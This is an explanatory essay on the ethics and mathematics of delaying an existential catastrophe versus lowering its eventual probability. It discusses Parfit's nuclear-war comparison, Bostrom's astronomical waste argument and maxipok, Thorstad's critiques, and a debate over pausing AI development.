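# Whether delaying an existential catastrophe has value only when the delay makes it less likely ever to happen

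## What is the difference between delaying a catastrophe and preventing it?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Besides human extinction, examples include a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Philosophers and economists who study such events mostly ask how to make them less likely. Some measures, however, only delay the catastrophe. A treaty may hold off a war for twenty years, or a moratorium may hold back a dangerous technology for ten, and afterwards the danger may be as great as before. Whether such a delay has any value is an ethical question, though much of the answer depends on calculations of risk.

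Definitions of existential catastrophe differ in detail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, probably the best known, is the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the drastic and permanent destruction of its potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) compares several definitions and leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value means the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. She deliberately leaves the fraction vague, and either 50% or 90% would do.

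The simplest definition Greaves considers, and rejects, is that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. One problem with this definition is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. She argues that the bad outcome is dying out early. An extinction that came as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters to a decision.

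Taken literally, then, nobody can prevent human extinction. A mission that deflects an asteroid moves the date of extinction from the day of the impact to some later day. If "delay" meant no more than moving the end to a later date, every successful prevention of extinction would be a delay, and anyone who thought delays worthless would have to think the asteroid mission worthless too. (This holds for extinction only. A permanent dictatorship is not inevitable, and a civilisation that stays clear of one until the stars go out has avoided it for good.)

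So the difference depends largely on what counts as "premature", which has no sharp boundary. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives some measures of how long humanity might last. A typical species survives for about a million years, of which humans have used some 300,000. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion, and descendants who reached other stars could last at least a thousand times longer than that. By any of these measures, an extinction in the year 3000 instead of 2100 is still premature. An extinction postponed by a billion years is less clearly so. A delay that long is as good as prevention, and anyone who values prevention has to value it too, though Greaves notes that it is controversial whether even premature extinction would be bad. The harder case is a delay of years, decades or perhaps centuries, after which the same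 premature catastrophe remains as likely as before.

### Hazard rate and eventual probability

Two quantities make "as likely as before" precise. The hazard rate is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened already, and it can change from year to year. The eventual probability is the chance that the catastrophe ever happens.

To get from one to the other, add up the hazard rate over all future time. The larger the sum, the smaller the chance of escape. The relation is not a simple subtraction, because each year's risk falls only on the histories that have survived so far: a 1% risk in the second year removes 1% of the 99% that got through the first. If h(t) stands for the hazard rate at time t, the result is

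eventual probability = 1 − exp(−∫h(t)dt), with the integral running from now to infinity.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this formula for human-made catastrophes. They exclude natural ones and cite an estimate that puts the natural hazard below one in 870,000 per year. Some such restriction is necessary because including every natural end of humanity would make the eventual probability 100% under any policy, as in Greaves's point about heat death.

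Suppose that the hazard rate is 1% a year and never changes. Humanity then has about a 37% chance of surviving the next century and less than a 1% chance of surviving the next five centuries. The chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero, so the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, after an average wait of 100 years. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* notes that the expected remaining lifetime stays the same under a constant hazard, so if humanity survived a century, its expected remaining lifetime would still be 100 years.

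If the annual risk is halved from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through a century rises to 61%, and the average time until the catastrophe doubles to 200 years. This matters to the people who live in those years, but the probability that the catastrophe eventually happens is still 100%.

Suppose instead that the danger ends after 50 years, perhaps because the weapons are gone or somebody has found a reliable defence. At 1% a year, the hazard adds up to 0.5, and the eventual probability of catastrophe is about 39%. At half that rate, it adds up to 0.25, and the probability is about 22%. Halving the rate therefore permanently prevents the catastrophe in about 17 out of every 100 possible histories.

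Halving the yearly risk of a catastrophe produces a pure delay if the danger lasts forever, because the catastrophe moves to a later date but its eventual probability stays the same. If the danger has an end, the same measure lowers the eventual probability, which is the only sense of prevention consistent with Greaves's point. A productive delay lies between these two cases. The postponement itself changes only the date, but during the extra time somebody does something that lowers the eventual probability.

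Prevention is possible even if the danger never ends completely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-run survival has a positive probability only if the hazard rate adds up to a finite sum over time. A rate that starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years meets this condition. Its sum is about 0.72, which gives a roughly 51% probability that the catastrophe eventually happens. A rate that falls only in proportion to 1/t does not meet the condition, because its sum grows without limit even though the rate approaches zero.

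*High risk, low reward*, a philosophical paper on the value of reducing existential risk, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value and carries the same risk. Under these assumptions, eliminating this century's risk without changing the risk in later centuries would be worth exactly one extra century, and eliminating all risk for N centuries would be worth N. A period of complete safety followed by a return to the old level of risk therefore amounts to delaying the catastrophe by the length of that period.

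This makes the usual way of reporting risk a poor guide. Forecasters tend to give the chance of extinction within a limited period, such as by 2100, and a measure can lower that figure without changing the eventual probability. *The discount rate is not zero*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an extreme example in which ten billion people face a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. An intervention reduces the ten-year risk to zero, but only by delaying extinction by one second. The ten-year figure makes the intervention look very successful, yet it adds only one second of life for each person, or 317 years in total.

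The philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe in a single century, from cumulative risk, the chance over many centuries. If the risk in each century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N, so a 20% risk per century comes to about 89% over ten centuries. Thorstad worries that small-looking changes in cumulative risk require enormous changes in period risk. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to stay below about two in a million. Many writers on the subject put the risk for the present century at 15 to 20%. Thorstad doubts that people alive now can do much about the risk in distant centuries, and if he is right, much of what is called prevention is really delay. The calculation depends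 mostly on the assumption that the risk will not soon fall permanently for some other reason.

### Delaying an event and delaying its cause

People might postpone a catastrophic event, and the literature's standard example is nuclear war. They might also postpone a technology that would make new kinds of catastrophe possible. These two delays can have quite different effects on the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, even when they are equally long.

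Take the 50-year danger again, and suppose it comes from a standoff between two armed powers that will end 50 years from now. If diplomats rule out war for the first ten years and the risk then returns to 1% a year, only 40 dangerous years remain, and the eventual probability of catastrophe falls from 39% to 33%. Now suppose the danger comes from a technology that nobody has built yet and that will be dangerous for the first 50 years of its use. If governments delay its introduction by ten years, all 50 dangerous years still follow, and the eventual probability stays at 39%.

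Ten peaceful years would be a pure delay if the standoff had no end, and the governments' delay would be productive if engineers spent those ten years making the technology safer. The difference depends on whether the danger ends at a fixed date or ends later when it starts later. Ord draws a similar distinction for the end of humanity. It may come from outside at a fixed time, as with a large asteroid, or from humanity's own technology, in which case slowing all progress by a year also postpones the end by a year.

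Some technologies may pose nearly all their risk when they are first introduced. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe such a case as an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster. Running the experiment sooner leaves that chance unchanged, and by the same reasoning so does running it later. Delaying it forever, however, would prevent the disaster. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* adds that the date of a one-off risk makes no difference to later prospects only if neither the size of the risk nor the hazard that follows depends on the date. Real technologies may well not meet these conditions.

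*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the distinction to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Delaying its creation would be productive because researchers would have more time to work on the alignment problem, which is how to get such a system to pursue what people want. But other dangers, such as synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, would continue during the delay, and a superintelligent system might have reduced them. The chance that some other existential catastrophe happens during the delay is called the background risk.

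Background risk also means that the eventual probability has to cover all existential catastrophes together. Suppose that people postpone a war for a century and an engineered plague kills everyone in the meantime. The war never happens, so measuring only the eventual probability of war would make the delay a success, even though it merely let a different catastrophe happen first.

### Two readings of the thesis

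The view that delay has value only when it lowers the eventual probability of catastrophe may mean that a pure delay is worth nothing (the strict reading), or that it is worth something, but a negligible amount compared with any change in the eventual probability (the comparative reading). The comparative reading claims much less than the strict one.

Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that it does not matter, from an impersonal point of view, when humanity disappears, and that people's concern for their successors is local and personal. If so, delay alone would have no impersonal value, as the strict reading holds, but neither would prevention, because humanity must end some day and preventing an early extinction also changes only the timing. Anyone who values prevention but not delay therefore needs to explain why ten million more years would matter a great deal if ten more would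 not matter at all.

How much value a delay has if the catastrophe still happens depends on how one values the lives of people in the extra years. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton asks why anyone should postpone human extinction. He sets the utilitarian answer, that doing so would increase total happiness, against the objection that there is reason to make people happy but not to make happy people. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter who has it or when. Ten extra years of good lives are therefore a gain even if the catastrophe immediately follows. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating more people is not in itself an improvement. A pure delay can still matter on this view because it lets people who are already alive live longer.

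The strict reading is therefore hard to reconcile with both views, at least when the extra years are good ones. The comparative reading fits them better. In Ord's framework, if humanity would last a million years once it got past its present dangers, bringing all its progress forward by one year matters about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of getting past them. Ord is discussing advances, but a pure delay of one year has about the same value if the average future year is about as good as the present one, and less if future years are better.

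The result depends heavily on the figure of a million years. With a constant risk of 20% per century, *High risk, low reward* values the entire future at only four times the value of a single century, so one more year is worth a four-hundredth of the total. In such a world, people can only delay the catastrophe, because they cannot lower the probability that it eventually happens.

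## What does Parfit's reasoning about nuclear war say about postponing one?

The best-known argument that a very long future is at stake comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. In the last section of the book he compares three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills 100%

Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. He believes most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thinks the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war is very much greater.

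The number of deaths supports the view most people hold. Nearly five billion people were alive in 1984, so the 99% war would have killed almost all of them and the 100% war only some fifty million more. Parfit's answer depends on counting people who have not been born yet. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, call this the long-run argument. As they set it out, it relies on a general form of the total view, and it is the basis for several published estimates of the value of protection against asteroids, climate change and pandemics.

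Parfit's factual premises are that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If a day stood for the whole of this possible history, civilisation so far would have taken a fraction of a second. A nuclear war that killed 99% of people might set the survivors back by several centuries, or a few hundredths of a second in Parfit's day, whereas one that killed everyone would eliminate almost all of that possible history.

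Parfit judges each outcome by how much it preserves of everything humanity could ever do or enjoy. The generation that fights the war accounts for a very small part of that total.

Parfit expects two different groups to agree with him. The first is classical utilitarians, who care about the sum of happiness. One of them, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, thought the destruction of mankind would be the greatest of all conceivable crimes. Utilitarians would think it so bad because of all the happiness it would prevent. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community, and expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. Parfit's own example is ethics without religion, which he thinks many people have studied systematically only since about 1960.

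### A fourth outcome

All three of Parfit's outcomes start from the same moment. He does not discuss the postponement of a nuclear war in this comparison or in his later remarks on human survival. An aside on nuclear deterrence, in an appendix, is about whether it is better to be truly disposed to carry out threats or merely to appear so. (It was McMahan (1986) who complained that arguments about deterrence left out the effects of nuclear war on future generations.)

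Parfit's premises imply that a 100% war fifty years from now would be slightly better than the same war today, but still worse than peace by nearly the whole of the future, though he does not draw this conclusion himself. Fifty years is one twenty-millionth of a billion years, or about four thousandths of a second on the scale where he compares those billion years to a day.

By Parfit's reasoning, a war now that kills 99% of people is also far better than a war fifty years from now that kills everyone, at least if the survivors recover. This is harder to accept than Parfit's own ranking. Fifty more years would let most people now alive live out most of their lives, while the 99% war would kill nearly all of them at once. Someone could prefer the postponed war without making an arithmetic mistake, for example because they hold a person-affecting view or give extra weight to people who already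 exist.

As in Ord's comparison, we can weigh delay against prevention. On these figures, postponing an otherwise certain war by fifty years is worth about as much as a one-in-twenty-million chance of preventing it. Bostrom later based an explicit argument about delay on this kind of comparison.

A long future makes other delays look small too. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) points out that people who want to influence the long-run future lose only a tiny proportion of its value if they wait a few centuries before acting. If they invested their money at a real return of 5%, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. He adds that this argument for waiting may fail if the present offers unusually good opportunities. A chance to prevent an imminent war would presumably be one.

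Although fifty years is a small fraction of a billion, it would contain 250 billion years of human life if the population held steady at five billion. The 99% war would kill about 4.95 billion people, who would lose some 200 billion years of life if they had forty years left on average. So a fifty-year postponement adds about as much life as the 99% war would take from its victims, and most people regard that war as the largest loss in Parfit's comparison. His reasoning therefore supports the comparative reading of the thesis but not the strict one.

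For people who care about the arts and sciences, the proportion is less clear, because achievements come at an uneven rate. In 1984, systematic non-religious ethics was about 24 years old by Parfit's dating, and fifty more years would have tripled its history. Those years could be worth much more than one part in twenty million. But if the highest achievements are centuries away, a fifty-year delay is too short to include them.

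Other accounts of why extinction is bad do not add up future goods. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, mentions philosophers who think humanity is itself valuable and that people should conserve it. It is not obvious what a pure delay achieves on their view, since the war still destroys humanity, only a little later.

### Does a later catastrophe count for less?

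Postponing a nuclear war looks valuable if we apply a social discount rate, as many economists do. This rate reduces the weight of future benefits and harms by a fixed percentage for every year until they happen. At 5% a year, a war fifty years away would count for about 9% as much as the same war today. Postponing the war by fifty years would then remove more than nine tenths of its badness, even though it would still kill everyone.

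In another appendix, Parfit accepts discounting sums of money for inflation, but he thinks it is a mistake to discount deaths or suffering merely because they come later. At a rate of 5% a year, he says, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The correct figure is nearer 300 million, but that result is hardly more acceptable.) Without a discount rate, the distant future keeps its full weight, as his comparison of the three outcomes requires. It also means that moving a catastrophe to a later date does not by itself make it less bad.

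One argument for discounting distant harms is that they are less likely to happen. Parfit's reply comes close to the distinction between pure and productive delay. He considers radiation that might escape either next year or in 400 years. Nobody would have an adequate defence next year, but somebody may invent a countermeasure or a cure by the later date. If so, the later escape is less worrying because it is less likely to kill anyone. Parfit insists that this lower probability is the reason, since a discount rate would give the later deaths less weight even if no cure ever came.

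It may also matter that a later catastrophe kills different people. Parfit imagines a community that buries nuclear waste where it will be safe for at least three centuries. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands. By then the policy has affected who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have existed if the community had chosen a safer policy. Their lives were worth living, so the choice was worse for none of them. Parfit thinks the catastrophe is clearly a bad effect, and he concludes that a choice can have a bad effect without being bad for anyone.

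A postponed war would have many victims of this sort. Everyone born during the fifty years would owe their existence to the postponement and could hardly complain of it, but on Parfit's view their early deaths would still count in full. The postponed war might even kill more people, since a 100% war would kill over eight billion today, compared with under five billion in 1984. On the total view, the later war is still the better outcome if the years between were good, because all those people got to live first.

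### Reaching safety

Parfit's 1984 comparison gives a reason to think a long future is possible, though a habitable planet does not guarantee that humanity will survive to live on it. His later remarks add a reason to think it might. In the second volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit (2011) calls the present "the hinge of history". He writes that if people act wisely for the next few centuries, humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could if necessary spread through the galaxy. In the third volume, Parfit (2017) goes further and says that by spreading they "could end these risks".

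In both passages, a good outcome depends on surviving a limited period of danger. This is close to the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will be very low if humanity survives the present period. If so, surviving the next century is valuable mostly because of what comes after the danger has passed.

MacAskill complains that Parfit's written work asserts the importance of the present without arguing for it. MacAskill found one argument, in a talk Parfit gave at the Oxford Union in 2015. Parfit said that human history might end soon in several ways, though probably not through nuclear war. His simplest example was a very large asteroid, and his remedy was to settle other planets. That makes sense for asteroids, since a single impact can destroy only one planet. Distance would less obviously protect people from a danger that settlers could take with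 them, such as a weapon or a hostile ideology, and Parfit does not address such dangers in the passage MacAskill quotes.

Fifty years is one part in twenty million of a billion-year future, but if Parfit is right about the dangerous period and it lasts three centuries, fifty years is a sixth of it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year during those centuries and zero afterwards, which makes the eventual probability of catastrophe about 45%. If diplomats rule out war for the first fifty years and the dangerous period still ends on schedule, that probability falls to about 39%. A gain of nearly six percentage points in the chance of a billion-year future is worth about 58 million years in expectation.

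If safety also arrives fifty years later, the eventual probability stays at 45%, and humanity gains only the fifty years. The two cases differ in value by a factor of more than a million, even though those fifty years are equally peaceful in both. Parfit expects safety to come from settling the galaxy, so which case applies depends on whether people keep working toward that during the delay.

### If peace does not last

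Parfit's comparison treats peace as the start of a very long history. He says only that the past "may be" a tiny fraction of the whole, but his conclusion depends on a long future. If a war that kills everyone is bound to come, peace only postpones it to an unknown date. MacAskill makes the general point that if extinction risk stays high indefinitely, the grounds for putting enormous value on reducing it no longer hold. *High risk, low reward*, which opens with Parfit's case, develops this point into a challenge to his followers.

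A permanent hazard can even reverse Parfit's ranking. If the hazard is always 1% a year, peace gives humanity 100 more years on average. Suppose the survivors of the 99% war face the same hazard, and their numbers grow at a steady rate until they regain the old population after three centuries. Most of these histories end before the recovery is complete. On average, the 99% war leaves about 12% of the years of life that peace would have brought. The difference between peace and the 99% war is then about seven times as large as the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war, so most people are right that the first difference is greater.

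Parfit's ranking can hold even if humanity's future is far shorter than a billion years. If recovery takes three centuries, the 99% war eliminates at most three centuries of life at full population, and the 100% war eliminates everything after that as well. The step from the 99% war to the 100% war is therefore the larger one whenever humanity would otherwise last more than about 600 years on average. But if the future is only 600 years long, a fifty-year postponement is worth a twelfth of it. Someone could agree with Parfit about which step is larger and still think a pure delay very valuable. The delay becomes negligible only if the future is enormously long, which is a much stronger assumption than his ranking requires.

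The ranking is also based on the assumption that the survivors recover. If their numbers stayed at 1% of the pre-war population for the whole billion years, the 99% war would have destroyed 99% of the future happiness, and the utilitarians in Parfit's first group would have to agree with most people. His second group might not, since a small population could still produce great art and science, given enough time.

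Finally, Parfit's reasoning depends on the future being good. In *Would extinction be so bad?*, the philosopher Roger Crisp (2021) thinks that the amount of suffering on Earth makes the value of its continued existence an open question. Parfit took this doubt seriously, but in *On What Matters* he is inclined to believe that the past has been worth it in utilitarian terms, because it has contained more happiness than suffering. In a talk transcribed on the Effective Altruism Forum, he allows that a bleak view was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, and he bases his own hopes on what later generations could achieve.

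This doubt affects delay and prevention differently, because the value of a pure delay depends on what the extra fifty years are like, while the value of prevention depends on the whole future. If the next fifty years contained more suffering than happiness, but later centuries contained far more happiness than suffering, then on the total view a pure delay would make things worse, while preventing the war would still be very valuable.

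## Why would only the eventual probability matter?

Parfit compared catastrophes but never estimated the value of delay. Bostrom (2003) did in *Astronomical Waste*, but he considered delays in settling space, which postpone something good rather than something bad, such as a war. His paper is still the source of the best argument that the date of a catastrophe hardly matters, because he concludes that utilitarians should care far more about whether humanity reaches a large future than about when.

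### What a slow start costs

Bostrom begins by observing that nearly all the energy of the stars now goes to waste. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so every year before it does so is a loss. He estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he takes to have roughly 10^13 stars. He supposes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could power 10^25 simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 per second.

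For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, Bostrom gives a second estimate. If ten billion biological humans lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and over 10^13 lives would be lost for each second of delay. He rejects a much higher published figure, 10^46 lives per century, as a lower bound because it assumes that people could use all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

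Bostrom thinks utilitarians should focus more on whether humanity ever settles the supercluster than on how soon. By these numbers, settling it one second sooner would still mean at least ten trillion more lives, which seems like an overwhelming reason to hurry. But the delays that people can realistically affect last years or decades, while galaxies last billions of years. A ten-year delay would therefore remove only ten years from a settled future that an existential catastrophe would prevent entirely.

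He then says that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He does not show the arithmetic, but if the settled future would last a billion years, one percent of it is 10 million years.

The exact figure depends on how likely humanity is to survive. Let s be the chance of reaching the settled future, T its length and D the delay. A delay that raises s by one percentage point breaks even when

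(s + 0.01)(T − D) = sT, which gives D = 0.01T/(s + 0.01).

If the future would last a billion years and the chance of survival is 80%, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 12.3 million years. If the chance is 50%, the break-even delay is 19.6 million years. The minimum is 10 million years, when the extra percentage point makes survival certain. The break-even delay grows in proportion to the length of the future.

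This calculation doesn't depend on the number of minds, because both sides of the comparison count years of the same settled supercluster. Someone who finds simulated minds absurd can therefore still accept the ten-million-year figure, provided they accept the billions of years.

*Astronomical waste*, a reference entry, notes that the term strictly means the cost of delayed expansion into space, but writers often use it for the cost of failing to expand, such as the loss if an asteroid made humanity extinct. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the cost of failure.

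### The rule of 2013

In 2003 Bostrom summed up his conclusion as "Minimize existential risk!" In 2013 he restated it as a rule of thumb called maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome. The rule, as quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), is that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's 2013 case for the rule does not depend on space travel. In his scenario, as Thorstad describes it, a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which amounts to 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of losing those lives by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million of them in expectation. Bostrom called this scenario conservative. Thorstad disagrees, because humanity may well die out much sooner and standard population models give a significant chance that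 the population will fall far below a billion.

Under maxipok, two policies with the same eventual probability of catastrophe score the same, even if the catastrophe would come next week under one and in ten thousand years under the other. This may do little harm as advice about where to put one's efforts, but as a claim about value it amounts to the strict reading, which the 2003 argument does not establish. Bostrom argued there that risk outweighs timing, which still gives timing some weight.

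### Adding the gained years

Bostrom's break-even calculation leaves out the years that people gain when a catastrophe comes later. With those included, the value of a delay has three components:

- **The years gained.** If the catastrophe comes anyway, humanity has had the length of the delay as extra time.
- **The gain in safety.** This is the fall in the eventual probability, multiplied by the worth of the long future.
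- **The cost of waiting.** If no catastrophe comes, the delay may have put off something good for no benefit.

In symbols,

value of the delay = p·d + f·L − (1 − p)·c

Here p is the eventual probability with the delay in place, d is the length of the delay in years, and f is the fall in the eventual probability. L is the value of the long future, and c is the value of whatever the delay puts off. Value is measured in years like the present one. A long future worth a million such years might last a million years at today's level, or ten thousand years that are each a hundred times better.

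A treaty that delays a war postpones nothing desirable, so c can be zero, whereas a moratorium on a useful technology also postpones its benefits. Suppose the treaty delays the war by ten years and leaves a 20% chance that it eventually happens. The expected gain from the delay is two years, because there is a 20% chance that humanity would need the extra ten. The gain in safety is worth the same when f·L also equals two.

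| Worth of the long future, in present years | Fall in eventual probability worth two years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 1 million | 2 in a million |
| 1 billion | 2 in a billion |
| 10^22 | 2 in 10^22 |

The last row uses Bostrom's biological estimate. A supercluster of 10^23 people has 10^13 times the population of an Earth with ten billion people, and it lasts a billion years.

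If the long future is worth a million years, a treaty that also cut the eventual probability of catastrophe from 20% to 19% would gain 10,000 years by lowering the risk and only 1.9 by postponing the catastrophe. Whether the treaty lowers the risk at all then matters far more than how long it lasts. If it instead raised the eventual probability by more than two in a million, perhaps because the two sides used the ten years to build more weapons, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate the chance of a war that precisely, so a delay that seems to leave the risk unchanged may have an unnoticed effect on it that matters more than the years gained.

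If the future lasted a thousand years, the treaty's two benefits would be much closer in value. Cutting the eventual probability by one percentage point would still be worth more than the delay, at ten years compared with 1.9, but cutting it by a tenth of a point would be worth only one year. Someone could then reasonably care about both the delay and the eventual probability.

Ord's mathematical framework shows why the gap in value between delaying a catastrophe and reducing its probability widens as humanity's future gets longer. A delay that postpones all progress along with the end of humanity adds a short period of life at the present level, and the value of that period does not depend on how long humanity's future is. Reducing near-term existential risk raises the expected value of the whole future, so its value grows with both the length of that future and how good the average year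 is.

If the future is twice as long, a given reduction in risk is worth twice as much, while the value of a ten-year delay stays the same. A long enough future therefore makes any reduction in risk, however small, worth more than the delay. This is the best argument for the comparative reading, and it holds even if the ten extra years would be excellent.

### Is a halt free extra time?

People used this argument in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI development. One participant imagined that all research on making AI more capable stopped overnight, worldwide. Wouldn't that give humanity more time, and be valuable for that reason alone?

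Another participant replied, mainly for Bostrom's reason, that extra time before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the whole world) has little value apart from its effect on existential risk. This participant would probably trade every second of good human life in history so far for about a minute a thousand years from now, if the risk stayed the same. The trade is less strange if one accepts Bostrom's numbers, because one minute in a supercluster of 10^23 people contains about 190 quadrillion years of life, vastly more than all of human history. But a population spread across the supercluster could not exist within a thousand years, since even light takes many millions of years to cross it.

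The same participant gave two weaker reasons. First, the present world may contain more suffering than happiness when farmed and wild animals are included, in which case extra time could be bad. The participant called this a rather weird argument that almost never affected their actions. Second, earlier AI might reduce other existential risks, for example by speeding up vaccine research, but the participant gave this little weight.

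The person who had asked about free time accepted much of this. They had been assuming that transformative AI would be a net harm if it arrived while the world was so badly prepared. They also thought that extra time would be worth substantially more if transformative AI was going to cause an existential catastrophe. The calculation supports this, because if the catastrophe is certain and nothing can change that, p is 100%, a ten-year halt gains ten full years, and there is no long future to compare them with. The claim that extra time matters only through existential risk therefore requires some chance of escaping the catastrophe.

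A third participant quoted Bostrom's ten-million-year figure. The opponent of free time had put the chance of doom from AI at about 40%, all things considered, and the third participant argued that a risk that high made a pause extremely valuable because of its effect on existential risk. The reply was that it was quite unclear whether extra time would lower the risk at all.

A 40% risk leaves much to gain from lowering it, but a pause might not lower it. If the long-term future is worth a million years, a ten-year pause would gain about four years through postponement, and a change of four in a million in the eventual probability of catastrophe would be enough to double that gain or cancel it. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post in the same debate, predicted that political pressure would make a pause hard to lift gradually, which would increase the danger of a sudden jump in AI capabilities.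 If so, a pause could make catastrophe more likely, and the extra years would do little to make up for that. By the end of the exchange, both sides were treating the eventual probability as the main issue, and they disagreed about whether a pause would raise or lower it.

### What the argument depends on

If the years gained are good ones, p·d is positive however large L is, so they still have value, though a vast future can make that value relatively small. When two policies have the same eventual probability of catastrophe and the same long future, the one with the larger p·d is better.

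Even the comparative reading depends on the long future being very valuable, and Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that it is. He examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes, which assumes that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, or ten thousand centuries. Thorstad points out that the estimate leaves out the background risk from all other existential catastrophes. At a total risk of 20% per century, the expected future is only four centuries, the figure in *High risk, low reward*, and at 1% it is 99 centuries.

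In the most favourable of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, a $250 billion programme that cut biological risk by a relative 1% would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad's correction for a 20% risk per century raises this to between $50 and $200.

The same correction changes the break-even points for a delay. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of suffering a particular catastrophe, and a treaty would postpone it by ten years while all other risks continue afterwards. The treaty then adds two expected years. If the other risks come to 1% per century, the long future is worth about 9,900 years, so those two years are worth as much as cutting the chance of the catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. At 20% per century, the long future is worth only 400 years, and the equivalent cut is 0.5 percentage points. Governments might struggle to reduce a risk by that much,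 so in such a world postponement is a serious alternative to prevention.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that we don't need to be sure the future will be long. If there is even a 1% chance that the danger soon ends for good and a future worth a million years follows, that possibility alone makes L at least 10,000. I find no fault in the arithmetic, but the reply can go too far.

The same multiplication applies to much smaller chances. A one-in-a-trillion chance of Bostrom's supercluster, which is worth 10^22 present years, has an expected value of ten billion present years. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it recommends giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one, and many of them consider fanaticism a reason to reject a theory.

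One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a utopia of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. It suggests that, by common-sense standards, no future is good enough to justify giving up the certainty of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of extinction. If so, no future is more than a thousand times as good as the utopia. A supercluster of 10^23 people has a trillion times the utopia's population, so most of Bostrom's extra lives would add almost no value. The long future could still be worth a great deal, since the utopia itself might last a very long time.

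### Better futures at the same risk

*Beyond Existential Risk* also gives people who care about the very long run a reason to doubt maxipok. An action can change the probability of existential catastrophe, or it can change how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok counts only the change in probability. This would be reasonable if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and if no action could produce anything in between.

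One reason to expect this, given by Bostrom, is that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best one. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies with the case of an immortal dictator who rules the whole world, so that the future depends on what the dictator wants. The dictator might discover what is morally good and not care, or might avoid finding out.

A second example shows how maxipok can recommend the worse option. In it, terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century, which a strong world government would remove. But that government would be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future 5% worse at all times. Humanity can expect 99% of the value of its future without the world government but only 95% with it. Maxipok still favours the government because it removes the extinction risk.

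This matters for delay because some decisions may become effectively permanent, such as who controls advanced AI, what legal rights digital minds have, or who owns the resources of space. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes postponing some of these decisions so that people have longer to think. Suppose a pure delay of this kind leaves the eventual probability of catastrophe at 20% but makes the future 1% better if humanity survives. Waiting then counts as a gain in the sum instead of a loss, because it improves what comes later. The gain is 0.8% of the worth of the long future, the same as from lowering the eventual probability by 0.8 percentage points. If the long future is worth a million years, that is 8,000 years.

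So the eventual probability may not be all that matters, even to someone who ignores the value of the extra years. It is hard to say how often a delay would improve the future in this way, because people might use the time to think, or the most powerful might use it to entrench themselves.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on his stated ethical assumptions that a person's welfare counts no less when many others are happy, and that later welfare counts no less for being later. He thinks both assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. But if the future stays at about the present level, there is little room for discounting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future of that kind is worth only 100 present years. Postponing an imminent catastrophe with a 20% eventual probability by ten years would then be worth as much as lowering that probability by about 1.9 percentage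 points.

The total view matters more. Bostrom also asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, each person would lose about 40 years of life on average in a sudden extinction. Bostrom compares this loss to poverty, hunger and disease, and says reducing existential risk would then be very important but not completely dominant.

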